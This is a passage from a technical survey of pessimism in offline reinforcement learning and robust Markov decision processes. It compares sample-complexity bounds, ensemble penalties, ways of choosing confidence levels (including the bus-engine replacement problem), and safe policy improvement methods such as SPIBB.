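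The table compares the bounds. Its multiples are for 100 states and $\gamma = 0.98$, and they leave out constants and logarithms. The Hoeffding row has a fifth power because Rashidinejad and colleagues split the data among the rounds of value iteration, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Method | Order of the sample size | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding penalty, Rashidinejad and colleagues | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2)$ | 2,500 |
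| Coverage-based L1 set, Wang and colleagues | $S^2C^*/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ | 5,000 |
| Value-based chi-squared set, Wang and colleagues | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, once the record is large enough | 1 |
| Bernstein penalty, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ | 1 |

The value-based set's bound applies only once the record exceeds about $1/((1-\gamma)SC^*\mu_{\min}^2)$ transitions, a requirement not reflected in the bound's order. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the data-collecting policy's lowest nonzero frequency for any state and action. With 100 states, $C^*=2$ and a pair that appears once in a million transitions, the requirement is about 250 billion transitions, even if the optimal policy never uses that pair. The Bernstein penalty has no such requirement.

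The constant 48 also makes the set very large in small problems. In the two-action example, the planner would switch to the risky action only after about 15,500 trials, compared with 289 for the L1 set. Wang and colleagues remark that the value-based set lies inside the coverage-based one, but with their constants this is true only if there are at least 96 states.

In practice the set can still work well. Wang and colleagues tested it on a random MDP with 30 states and 20 actions and on a small grid world, adding 40 transitions at a time. Planning with the set found the optimal policy with relatively little data, about as fast as the Bernstein penalty did. The plug-in method took much longer and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

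### Does minimax optimality favour pessimism?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, argue that these results do not single out pessimism. They study one decision among $k$ actions with fixed trial counts $n_i$, and compare all rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plug-in rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that prefers actions with little data.

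No rule can guarantee a loss below the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule in the family achieves this order, up to logarithms, for any $\alpha$ within the usual confidence width. A pessimistic rule does worst when the data contain few trials of the best action, and an optimistic rule does worst when they contain few trials of a bad action. When the counts are fixed, the comparison includes both kinds of problem.

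The two-action example has the same symmetry. After seven successes in ten trials, a cautious planner takes the safe action. It earns 1 less than the plug-in planner if the true success rate is 0.7 and 1 more if it is 0.5.

This does not contradict the minimax results for pessimism, because those take the worst case over problems with a given $C^*$. A small $C^*$ means that the data contain plenty of the optimal policy's actions. Pessimism is optimal if the people who collected the data often chose those actions, which is an assumption of the theorem.

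Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule there is a problem on which it loses many times more than another minimax-optimal rule, and that the ratio of the two losses grows without limit as data accumulate. This is less serious than it sounds, because the actions in the pair of problems used in the proof differ in value by a fixed amount, so both losses shrink exponentially while their ratio grows.

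Two of their other results favour pessimism. Suppose the record contains many trials of each of $m$ actions, picked at random from $k$, and one trial of each of the rest. The pessimistic rule then has a better loss bound than the optimistic one with probability at least $1 - 1/\binom{k}{m}$. This lower limit is 50% for two actions with $m=1$ and 99.6% for ten actions with $m=5$. The pessimistic rule can do well if just one of the well-tried actions is good, whereas the optimistic rule does well only if the record rules out the bad actions. In simulations with two actions, each rule won half the time, but as the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule was the best in nearly all problems.

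The other argument for pessimism compares each rule's loss with the error that a good statistician would make in estimating the optimal action's value if told which action it was. The pessimistic rule's loss stays within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ of that error, where $n$ is the total number of trials, while the ratio can be arbitrarily worse for the plug-in and optimistic rules. The pessimistic rule therefore does well whenever the data contain enough information about the best action. This gives planners who accept the comparison a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't help those who suspect that the data include few or no trials of the best action.

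### From visit counts to ensembles

A robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every visit count is zero or one. The agent needs some measure of how much similar experience it has. For problems in which the rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$, Jin and colleagues use

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,$$

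where the sum runs over the record. If every state and action has its own feature, this is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, the familiar penalty with one extra visit. If pairs share features, a visit to one also reduces the penalty for the others.

Neural networks learn their features from the data, so this formula has no fixed $\phi$ to use. Most methods instead train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. The agent subtracts a penalty $\lambda U(s,a)$, where $U$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ is a weight that must be tuned. This penalty has no coverage guarantee, because the networks may agree on a wrong answer.

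Researchers usually compare such methods on D4RL, a collection of records from simulated robots. It includes records from untrained, partly trained and expert policies. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adapts robust policy iteration to offline reinforcement learning. Its ambiguity set is an ensemble of transition models, and each Bellman update uses the model that gives the lowest value. Each new policy multiplies the old policy's action probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the robust value of an action. A larger $\alpha$ keeps successive policies closer together. Lin and colleagues prove that the Bellman update is a contraction and that the worst-case return over the set never falls from one policy to the next, provided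 the agent solves each round exactly.

On 18 D4RL datasets, the new method averages 89.1, and the next best, PMDB, averages 88.2. PMDB optimizes a percentile instead of the worst case. The new method is ahead on 11 datasets, by as much as 16.5 points on one from a walking robot, but it is 15 points behind on expert data from a running robot. This is weak evidence that optimizing the worst case is better than optimizing a percentile, because the average lead is only 0.9 points and most of the baseline scores come from other papers.

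The evidence that some pessimism helps is stronger. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst ensemble member with a random one, the score fell on all 18 records, by 1.2% to 71.9%. The spread between runs also grew, in one case by a factor of 34.

A method that uses the lowest prediction in the ensemble has no $\lambda$, but the size of the ensemble has a similar effect. If the members' predictions were independent and normal, the lowest of five would average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 would average 2.5. Adding networks to estimate the uncertainty better therefore also makes the agent more cautious.

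### Sets over action values

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the level of caution from the number of value networks in the ensemble. They start from SAC-N, which trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Taking the lowest estimate for each action gives a worst case over a box, which, like full rectangularity, ignores how the errors in the estimates for different actions are related.

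Their replacement is an ellipsoid around the mean estimate $\hat\mu$, shaped by the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the networks' estimates. For a policy that chooses actions with probabilities $\pi$, the worst-case value is

$$\pi^\top\hat\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\hat\Sigma\,\pi}.$$

The user sets $\Upsilon$ by choosing what share of the networks' estimates the ellipsoid should contain. If two actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that picks each with equal probability has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The ellipsoid, unlike the box, accounts for this reduction. Another version replaces the ensemble with one network that takes a random input and gives $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ directly, which achieves similar scores with much less computation.

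Chenreddy and Delage generated data with policies that ranged from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Each score below is an average over these policies, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100.

| Problem and record | Lowest ensemble estimate | 90% ellipsoid | Data-collecting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, 10 transitions per state | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 60 | 5 |
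| RiverSwim, 1,000 per state | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 104 | 89 |

CartPole and LunarLander are standard simulated tasks of balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The shape of the uncertainty set matters most when data are scarce; with large datasets, the ensembles agree and every method does well. In machine replacement and CartPole, the data-collecting policy beat both learned policies on the smallest datasets, so copying it would have been better.

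An ellipsoid that contained 90% of the estimates did slightly better than one that contained all of them. On the smallest RiverSwim records it scored 60 and the larger one 55; elsewhere they differed by at most one point. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that the smaller ellipsoid leaves out a few badly trained networks.

### The case for dropping the penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether offline agents need a penalty at all. Their method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 transition models as a rough posterior and maximizes the average return over it. The policy has a memory, so it can adapt during use to whichever model is closest to the truth.

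In one example, an agent chooses between two actions over 100 periods. The recorded data include only one of the actions, which succeeds half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for thin data always takes that action. The Bayesian agent tries the other one for a while, then settles on the better of the two. It loses a little during the trial if the untried action is worse, but gains for the rest of the run if it is better.

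Without a penalty, overestimation is the main danger. An agent that simulates $k$ periods with its model and then adds an estimate of the remaining value gives that estimate a weight of $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the weight is 0.90 after five periods and 0.13 after 100. Overestimation tends to occur in this final estimate, so long simulations reduce its effect, but they also let the model's errors accumulate. NEUBAY ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data, which often allows several hundred periods.

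This cut-off is a form of caution about thin data, although it does not lower any value directly. A stricter limit, at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the dataset, shortens the simulations. The average score on 12 D4RL datasets then falls from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent badly overestimates its values.

NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It scored 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. On mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, it scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method.

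Ni and colleagues sort the datasets by the quality of the policy that collected them and by how widely they cover states and actions. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately wide coverage. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. This broadly fits Xiao and colleagues' analysis, in which pessimism does well when the dataset contains good actions and badly when it lacks them.

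They also added penalties of different weights to NEUBAY. The table gives the average scores, leaving out the hand and maze tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | $\lambda=0.04$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
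| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

NeoRL is a benchmark similar to D4RL but with narrower data. On the D4RL tasks, a small penalty makes little difference on average, and a large one lowers performance. The comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version.

The results also differ widely between records, which the averages don't show. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopping-robot record and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a robot-hand record, but the two needed different weights. The method also assumes that the agent is allowed to experiment after deployment. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

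### Tuning without trying policies in the world

For each dataset, Ni and colleagues tuned two settings by running the trained policies in the true environment, and they reported the best results. They describe this as common practice, including for the methods they compare against. The published scores therefore reflect what a method can achieve after several policies have been tried in the true environment, which an offline planner cannot do.

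Two obvious ways to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ offline do not work. Choosing the weight with the highest predicted value always selects no penalty, because a larger $\lambda$ lowers every computed value. Testing the transition models on held-out data cannot distinguish between weights, because every weight uses the same models. The planner has to estimate what each candidate policy would earn, but it has the least evidence about policies computed with small penalties, because they stray furthest from the data.

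Ni and colleagues propose validating policies under the learned posterior in future work. A low score could show that a policy does badly under many plausible models. But if the ensemble is wrong about a region with no data, the same error will affect both the policy trained on the ensemble and the test based on it.

Another approach is to leave the level of caution open until deployment. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2023), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one value function that takes the confidence level as an input. The agent learns cautious and bold values together. During deployment, it can adjust its caution based on what it has observed so far, but it still has to gather those observations by acting in the world.

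## What pessimism costs and how to choose its level

An agent with adjustable caution still needs a reason to prefer one level to another. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, describe each policy by two numbers: its value under the nominal model and its worst-case value over the ambiguity set. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same worst-case value has a higher nominal value. These policies maximize

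$$\lambda\, v_{\text{nominal}}(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{worst}}(\pi)$$

for some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The plug-in policy maximizes the sum at $\lambda = 1$ and the robust policy at $\lambda = 0$.

If the nominal model is right, a planner who uses the robust policy loses the difference in nominal value between the nominal and robust policies. In the two-action example with an L1 radius of 0.3, the risky action has a nominal value of 7 and a worst-case value of 5.5, while the safe action is worth 6 in both cases. Choosing the safe action therefore lowers the nominal value by 1 and raises the worst-case value by 0.5. The weighted sum is higher for the risky action once $\lambda$ exceeds one third.

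Xu and Mannor compute the whole trade-off between nominal and worst-case cost for a machine that grows more expensive to run as it ages. The running costs are uncertain, but the transitions are known. The plug-in policy has a total cost of 16.79 under the nominal costs and 29.28 in the worst case, while the robust policy costs 18.76 and 25.68. A planner would prefer the robust policy to the plug-in policy if the nominal model had a weight below about 0.65. When only the rewards are uncertain, a version of the simplex method finds the best policy for every weight $\lambda$ in one pass, so the planner can see the whole trade-off before choosing.

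Uncertain transitions make the problem harder, because the best policy may depend on the past. In one example, a planner gives equal weight to the nominal model and the worst case. In one state, it chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. One path leads to this state under both models, and there the gamble is better, since $8+4$ exceeds $5+5$. Another path leads there only in the worst case; under the nominal model, it ends in a reward of 10 instead. A planner arriving by that path should take the sure 5, since the gamble is worth only 4. Because the right action depends on the path, ordinary dynamic programming over states cannot find the best policy.

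### What a confidence level leaves out

A confidence level of 95% is not enough to decide how much nominal value to give up, because it does not depend on how much value a wrong decision would lose. If the safe action were worth 6.9 instead of 6, rejecting the risky action would lose 0.1 instead of 1 under the true success rate, but the 95% set would be the same.

Alternatively, the planner can set a target and choose the policy that meets it over the largest ambiguity set. In the two-action example, only the risky action can meet a target of 6.5, and it does so for any L1 radius up to 0.1. If the target is 6 or less, the safe action meets it at every radius. With this method, the planner chooses a target instead of a confidence level, which a manager may find easier to justify.

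*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses a sequence of nested sets, each with its own probabilistic guarantee, instead of a single level of pessimism.

### Scoring confidence levels as decision rules

Blesch and Eisenhauer choose the confidence level $\omega$ by how well it performs. Each level defines a decision rule that turns any dataset the planner might receive into a policy. Before any data arrive, they score each rule by fixing a possible true model, drawing many datasets from it, and averaging the out-of-sample value of the resulting policies. They repeat this for other possible true models, which gives each rule one score per model.

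Usually no rule scores best under every possible true model, so the planner needs a criterion for choosing among them. Maximin picks the rule with the highest minimum score. Minimax regret picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the rule's score and that of the best policy for the true model. A Bayesian criterion picks the rule with the highest average score, weighting the possible true models by a prior.

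The two-action example is small enough to score exactly. The planner sees ten trials and builds a KL set with the chi-squared radius. Every $\omega$ below 0.50 gives the same decisions as the plug-in policy, which takes the risky action after seven or more successes. Higher levels require more successes before taking the risky action. The last row uses a set that contains every distribution.

| Confidence level $\omega$ | Successes needed | Lowest expected value | Largest regret | Average under a uniform prior |
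|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 7 | 5.83 | 0.36 | 6.70 |
| 0.50 to 0.85 | 8 | 5.94 | 0.71 | 6.64 |
| 0.85 to 0.987 | 9 | 5.99 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| Above 0.987 | 10 | Just under 6 | 2.03 | 6.29 |
| Every distribution | Never chosen | 6 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The plug-in rule is best under both minimax regret and the uniform prior, while the largest set is best under maximin. Moving from the plug-in rule to the usual 95% set raises the lowest expected value by only 0.16 but the largest regret by 0.89.

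### The bus replacement problem

Blesch and Eisenhauer apply the method to the bus-engine problem from John Rust's 1987 study of the maintenance manager Harold Zurcher. Each month Zurcher either does basic maintenance, which costs more as mileage builds up, or replaces the engine and resets the mileage to zero. He is uncertain how far each bus will travel in the next month.

The data contain 4,292 monthly observations from 37 buses. That is an average of 55 observations for each of the 78 mileage bins, and the ambiguity sets use this average. A bus travelled between 5,000 and 10,000 miles in about 60% of months and more than 10,000 miles in 1.2%. In the worst case for a bus at 75,000 miles, the probability of travelling more than 10,000 miles in a month rises from 1.2% to 1.7% at $\omega = 0.5$ and to 2.5% at $\omega = 0.95$.

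Caution makes the manager replace engines later, because if buses travel further each month, a new engine also soon becomes expensive to maintain, which reduces the benefit of replacement. At 75,000 miles, the manager chooses maintenance with probability 25% under the plug-in rule and 43% under the 95% rule. The choice is random because the model includes signs of wear that the analyst does not observe. In one simulated history, the manager replaces the engine after 20 months under the plug-in rule and after 24 months under the 95% rule.

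When the buses follow the 95% worst case, the plug-in policy does about 14% worse than its forecast. This gap doesn't measure how much a robust policy would have gained. It also assumes a large estimation error, because the ambiguity set is as wide as 55 observations would justify, although the nominal model pools all 4,292. If one distribution governs every bin, basing the set on the pooled data would cut the penalty to roughly a ninth.

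Blesch and Eisenhauer also compare the rules when the true model is the worst case for some other confidence level. The 95% rule beats the plug-in rule only if that level is about 0.5 or higher, while the 50% rule does so from about 0.2. A planner that guards against a large error therefore does worse than the plug-in planner when the actual error is moderate.

For the full comparison, they use 36 true models, which form a grid over the probabilities of the three possible monthly mileages in steps of 0.1. For each model, they draw 100 samples of 55 observations, compute policies for values of $\omega$ from 0 to 1, and simulate the results. The best $\omega$ is 0.36 under maximin, 0.1 under minimax regret, and 0 with a uniform prior, which is the plug-in rule.

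These levels give much smaller penalties than the usual $\omega = 0.95$. With three possible outcomes, the chi-squared radius at 0.95 gives a penalty of about 2.45 standard errors of the action's estimated value. The penalty is 0.94 standard errors at 0.36 and 0.46 at 0.1. Even the level chosen by the maximin criterion therefore gives less than 40% of the usual penalty.

### Why maximin need not favour the largest set

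A planner using maximin need not choose $\omega = 1$, which protects against every distribution. The criterion takes its minimum over true models before the data arrive, and each true model also generates the data. Suppose the true model is the worst possible one, in which every bus always travels the longest distance. Every observation is then the longest distance, so the plug-in planner learns the model exactly and does as well as a planner with $\omega = 1$. Under milder models, the planner with $\omega = 1$ ignores useful data and can do much worse.

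The plug-in rule is most vulnerable when samples often make the wrong decision look right. In the two-action example, this happens at a success rate of about 0.5, where seven or more successes in ten trials are fairly common. A moderate margin prevents most of these errors.

Maximin still chooses the largest set in that example, because the safe action earns 6 under every true model and no other rule can guarantee as much. In the bus problem, every policy's cost depends on how far the buses travel, so there is no equivalent safe action. Blesch and Eisenhauer show that maximin does not automatically choose the largest set, and whether it does depends on the problem.

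They also give an example in which the best rule has a simple formula. A player sees $n$ draws from an urn, guesses the share of black balls, and loses the square of the error. The best guess is a weighted average of the observed share and one half. The weight on one half is $2/(n+2)$ under a uniform prior and $1/(\sqrt n+1)$ under maximin. With 50 draws, these weights are about 0.04 and 0.12. Both shrink to zero as data accumulate, but the maximin weight shrinks much more slowly.

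### How far the bus result generalizes

The figures 0.36, 0.1 and 0 are hard to apply to other problems. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above Rust's estimates because, at the original costs, uncertainty about mileage had little effect on decisions, so the choice of $\omega$ would have mattered much less.

The grid of true models also excludes the estimated model, because every model on the grid gives each outcome a probability of at least 10%, and the estimated probability of the highest mileage is 1.2%. The uniform prior weights all models on the grid equally, including some that no bus operator would expect. A prior centred on similar fleets could lead to a different level of pessimism.

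In the simulations, one distribution governs every mileage bin, but the robust planner's uncertainty set is rectangular, so the planner chooses a separate worst case for each bin. A low $\omega$ may also appear best partly because it offsets this extra pessimism. With a set that accounted for the link between bins, a higher confidence level might do best.

The method can be applied to any problem that the planner can simulate. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since the planner has to solve a robust MDP for each combination of true model, sample and confidence level. The bus study required solving nearly 40,000 robust MDPs for a problem with only three monthly outcomes.

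### Trading the mean against the variance

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, choose the level of caution using only the data at hand. They study single decisions with a smooth, concave reward, such as how much stock to order. Instead of fixing a radius, they let the worst-case distribution move as far as it likes but charge it $1/\delta$ for each unit of divergence from the data. A larger $\delta$ makes movement cheaper and the decision more cautious. For KL divergence and small $\delta$, the planner in effect maximizes

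$$\text{mean reward} - \frac{\delta}{2}\times\text{variance of the reward}.$$

A little caution barely lowers the mean in this setting, because the mean varies smoothly with the decision and has zero slope at its maximum. The variance generally has a nonzero slope at the same point, so it starts to fall at once. Gotoh and colleagues show that with plenty of data the loss in the mean is proportional to $\delta^2$ and the fall in variance is proportional to $\delta$. For KL divergence, their formulas imply a loss in the mean of about $\delta/4$ for each unit of variance removed.

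Their method estimates this trade-off with the bootstrap, which treats the record as if it were the true distribution:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the record, with replacement.
2. Compute the robust decision from the new dataset for each candidate $\delta$.
3. Work out the mean and variance of each decision's reward under the original record.
4. Repeat many times, average the results, and add the variation in the mean across datasets to the variance.

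The planner then plots the mean against the variance and picks a $\delta$ beyond which more caution worsens the mean too much for the reduction in variance it brings. In an inventory simulation with known demand, the estimated curve got closer to the true one as the sample grew from 10 to 50 observations.

Gotoh and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio of ten industry groups, using 50 months of returns. At $\delta = 3$, the bootstrap estimate of the variance fell by 42% and the expected utility by only 0.07%. They judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable. Confidence sets at 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to $\delta = 55$, 58 and 63, which all lie at the very cautious end of the curve. A planner who only varies the confidence level within this usual range therefore never considers the better options. In three later periods of 50 months, the portfolios based on confidence sets had low variance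 but lost a substantial amount of expected utility.

Choosing $\delta$ by the estimated mean alone gave $\delta = 0$ for the portfolio, which removes the protection. In a breast cancer classification problem, the same criterion gave $\delta = 0.2$, which improved the estimated mean log-likelihood by 1.1% and lowered the variance by 33% compared with no robustness.

The benefit depends on whether the planner cares about variance. Most of this variance comes from the next random outcome, so a risk-neutral planner has no direct reason to give up expected reward to reduce it. But Gotoh and colleagues argue that a decision with widely spread rewards is also sensitive to model errors, so lower variance indicates better protection against them.

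The argument also works only if the decision can change gradually. In the two-action example, the planner takes either the risky action or the safe one. It could choose between them at random, but the expected reward would then fall in proportion to the probability of the safe action, so the loss from a little caution would no longer be negligible. The same problem arises in an MDP with a few distinct actions, so the result does not directly apply there.

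Blesch and Eisenhauer object that this approach considers only models near the one estimated from the data. That is a serious weakness if the data happen to be misleading, because the bootstrap draws from the same data. For a planner with good data, though, the approach has the advantage of ignoring models that the data have practically ruled out.

### Asking whether the data could detect the worst case

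Economists who use robust control also limit caution by computing the worst-case model for a given level of robustness and asking whether a statistician could tell it apart from the nominal model using the available data. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use this test to "discipline empirically plausible amounts of robustness".

The detection-error probability measures how hard the two models are to distinguish. Suppose a statistician sees a sample and picks whichever model makes it more likely. The measure is the average of two error rates:

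$$\tfrac12 \Pr(\text{pick worst case}\mid\text{nominal is true}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{pick nominal}\mid\text{worst case is true}).$$

The detection error probability is the chance that a statistical test on a sample picks the wrong one of two models. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and approaches zero when the sample almost always reveals the right one. The planner sets a minimum, perhaps 10%, and increases its caution until the probability for the worst-case model falls to that minimum. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang use this probability to constrain the single parameter that governs the preference for robustness in their model.

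In the two-action example with ten trials, a success rate of 0.5 has a detection-error probability of 26% against the nominal 0.7, so the planner has good reason to worry about it. A success rate of 0.6 becomes easier to rule out as trials accumulate at the same observed rate. With a 10% limit on the detection-error probability, the planner can ignore 0.6 and take the risky action after about 148 trials. With a 20% limit, this takes about 64 trials.

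For a single probability, the test is nearly equivalent to a confidence interval. The edge of a 95% interval has a detection-error probability of about 16%. The two approaches differ much more when there are many next states. In the earlier problem with 100 equally likely next states and 3,881 visits, the L1 radius is 0.2. The worst case removes all the probability from the ten best next states, although the record contains about 39 visits to each. Its detection-error probability is zero, so passing the test would require a smaller set.

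The detection-error probability can also change how economists interpret behaviour, because it helps them judge whether doubts about a model are reasonable. QuantEcon's lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes a 2009 finding by Barillas and colleagues that modest doubts of this kind can replace very high risk aversion as an explanation of asset prices.

A planner can use this test, like a confidence level, to judge which models are plausible, but not to decide how much performance to give up for protection against them. Guarding against a worst case may sacrifice too much performance even when that case is hard to detect. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting extreme levels of caution than for choosing among moderate ones.

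### Measuring the gain over an existing policy

Many organisations already have a policy in use, called the baseline, and mainly want to avoid replacing it with something worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\bigl[v^{\pi,P} - v^{\pi_B,P}\bigr].$$

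Here $\pi_B$ is the baseline. Keeping the baseline gives a gain of zero under every model, so the maximum cannot be negative. If the ambiguity set contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

Evaluating both policies under the same model is important. In a common alternative, the planner accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value exceeds the baseline's best-case value, which compares the two policies under different models. When the uncertainty is large, even a policy identical to the baseline fails this test.

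Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has one well-understood state and one uncertain state. A new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state, and both policies take the same action in the second. That action could be worth anything from −10 to 10. The test compares the new policy's worst-case value, −9, with the baseline's best-case value, 10, and rejects the improvement. But the new policy earns 1 more under every model, with 11 instead of 10 at best and −9 instead of −10 at worst. The shared uncertainty cancels when the planner compares the policies under the same model.

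In this case, ordinary worst-case planning would still find the new policy, since −9 is better than −10, and would fail only at the acceptance test. If the planner could also quit for a sure reward of 0, it would quit, because 0 is better than a worst case of −9. If the uncertain action is really worth 8, the baseline then earns 8, the improved policy earns 9, and the robust planner earns 0.

Relative pessimism favours whatever is already in use. In the two-action example, an L1 radius of 0.3 allows success rates from 0.55 to 0.85. Replacing the safe action with the risky one could lose 0.5, and replacing the risky action with the safe one could lose 2.5, so the planner keeps whichever action it started with. An ordinary robust planner would choose the safe action in both cases.

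As with s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomize. If one change gains 1 only under the first of two models and another gains 1 only under the second, choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an average gain of 1/2 under either model.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for a rectangular ambiguity set. The worst case is now the single model that minimizes the new policy's return relative to the baseline's, so it can no longer be found separately for each state. If the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Their approximate algorithm assumes they are known, because the baseline has usually generated most of the data. In a simulated website problem, the algorithm gained clearly more than ordinary robust planning when samples were few, while the plug-in policy could be much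 worse than the baseline.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out a weakness in that approximation. If the baseline takes every action with nonzero probability, assuming its transition probabilities are exact means assuming the whole nominal model is exact, so the algorithm returns the plug-in policy.

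Their own method, SPIBB, sets a minimum visit count $N_\wedge$. For every state-action pair with fewer visits, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of taking that action. SPIBB chooses the other probabilities by planning with the nominal model. Suppose the baseline takes three actions in a state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has too few visits. The new policy keeps the 0.2 for the third action and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. Ordinary policy iteration can handle this restriction, so SPIBB runs about as fast as plug-in planning.

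In the two-action example, SPIBB can beat worst-case planning when the baseline tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe and risky actions. This baseline earns 6.5 on average. After ten trials, a robust planner with a radius of 0.3 takes the safe action and earns 6, which is worse than the baseline. SPIBB with a minimum of 20 trials still tosses the coin at that point, and switches to the action that looks better once it has enough.

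The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{predicted gain}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the predicted gain is the improvement over the baseline under the nominal model. Laroche and colleagues use a grid with 25 states and four actions, where $\gamma = 0.95$, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6. If the predicted gain is ignored, the formula requires about 33 million visits to each pair that the planner changes to achieve a $\zeta$ of 0.1 at 95% confidence. In their experiments, they set the minimum to values such as 10 or 20, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at those values.

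Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduce the number of visits required by changing the proof, while leaving the algorithm unchanged. They replace each transition with a series of steps that have at most two outcomes, which removes the $2^S$ term. The required number of visits then grows logarithmically instead of linearly with the number of states. This would roughly halve the requirement on a 25-state grid, and the reduction is much greater in large problems.

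The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Laroche and colleagues ran each grid test 100,000 times and looked at the average result and the worst 1% of runs. The plug-in policy improved on the baseline on average but sometimes failed badly, even with large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB stayed close to or above the baseline in nearly all settings, even in the worst 1% of runs. The robust MDP did worse than the plug-in policy on average because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never headed for the goal.

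Subtracting a penalty for rarely tried actions worked very well on the grid at a weight of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the plug-in method, and at 0.004 or more it avoided the goal too. SPIBB was less sensitive to its setting, since a higher minimum count moves it towards the baseline rather than towards an arbitrary cautious policy.

SPIBB is more useful when the baseline policy is good, because it partly copies that policy. On random problems with a strong baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst runs. When the baseline was poor, the plug-in and penalty methods did better on small datasets and were also safer.

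*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that earlier "soft" versions of these methods, which allow small departures from the baseline policy instead of applying a strict cut-off, are not provably safe. It offers a corrected version but finds that the safety guarantees are useful only with huge amounts of data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the planner doesn't know the baseline exactly.

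### A reference policy that the data do not cover

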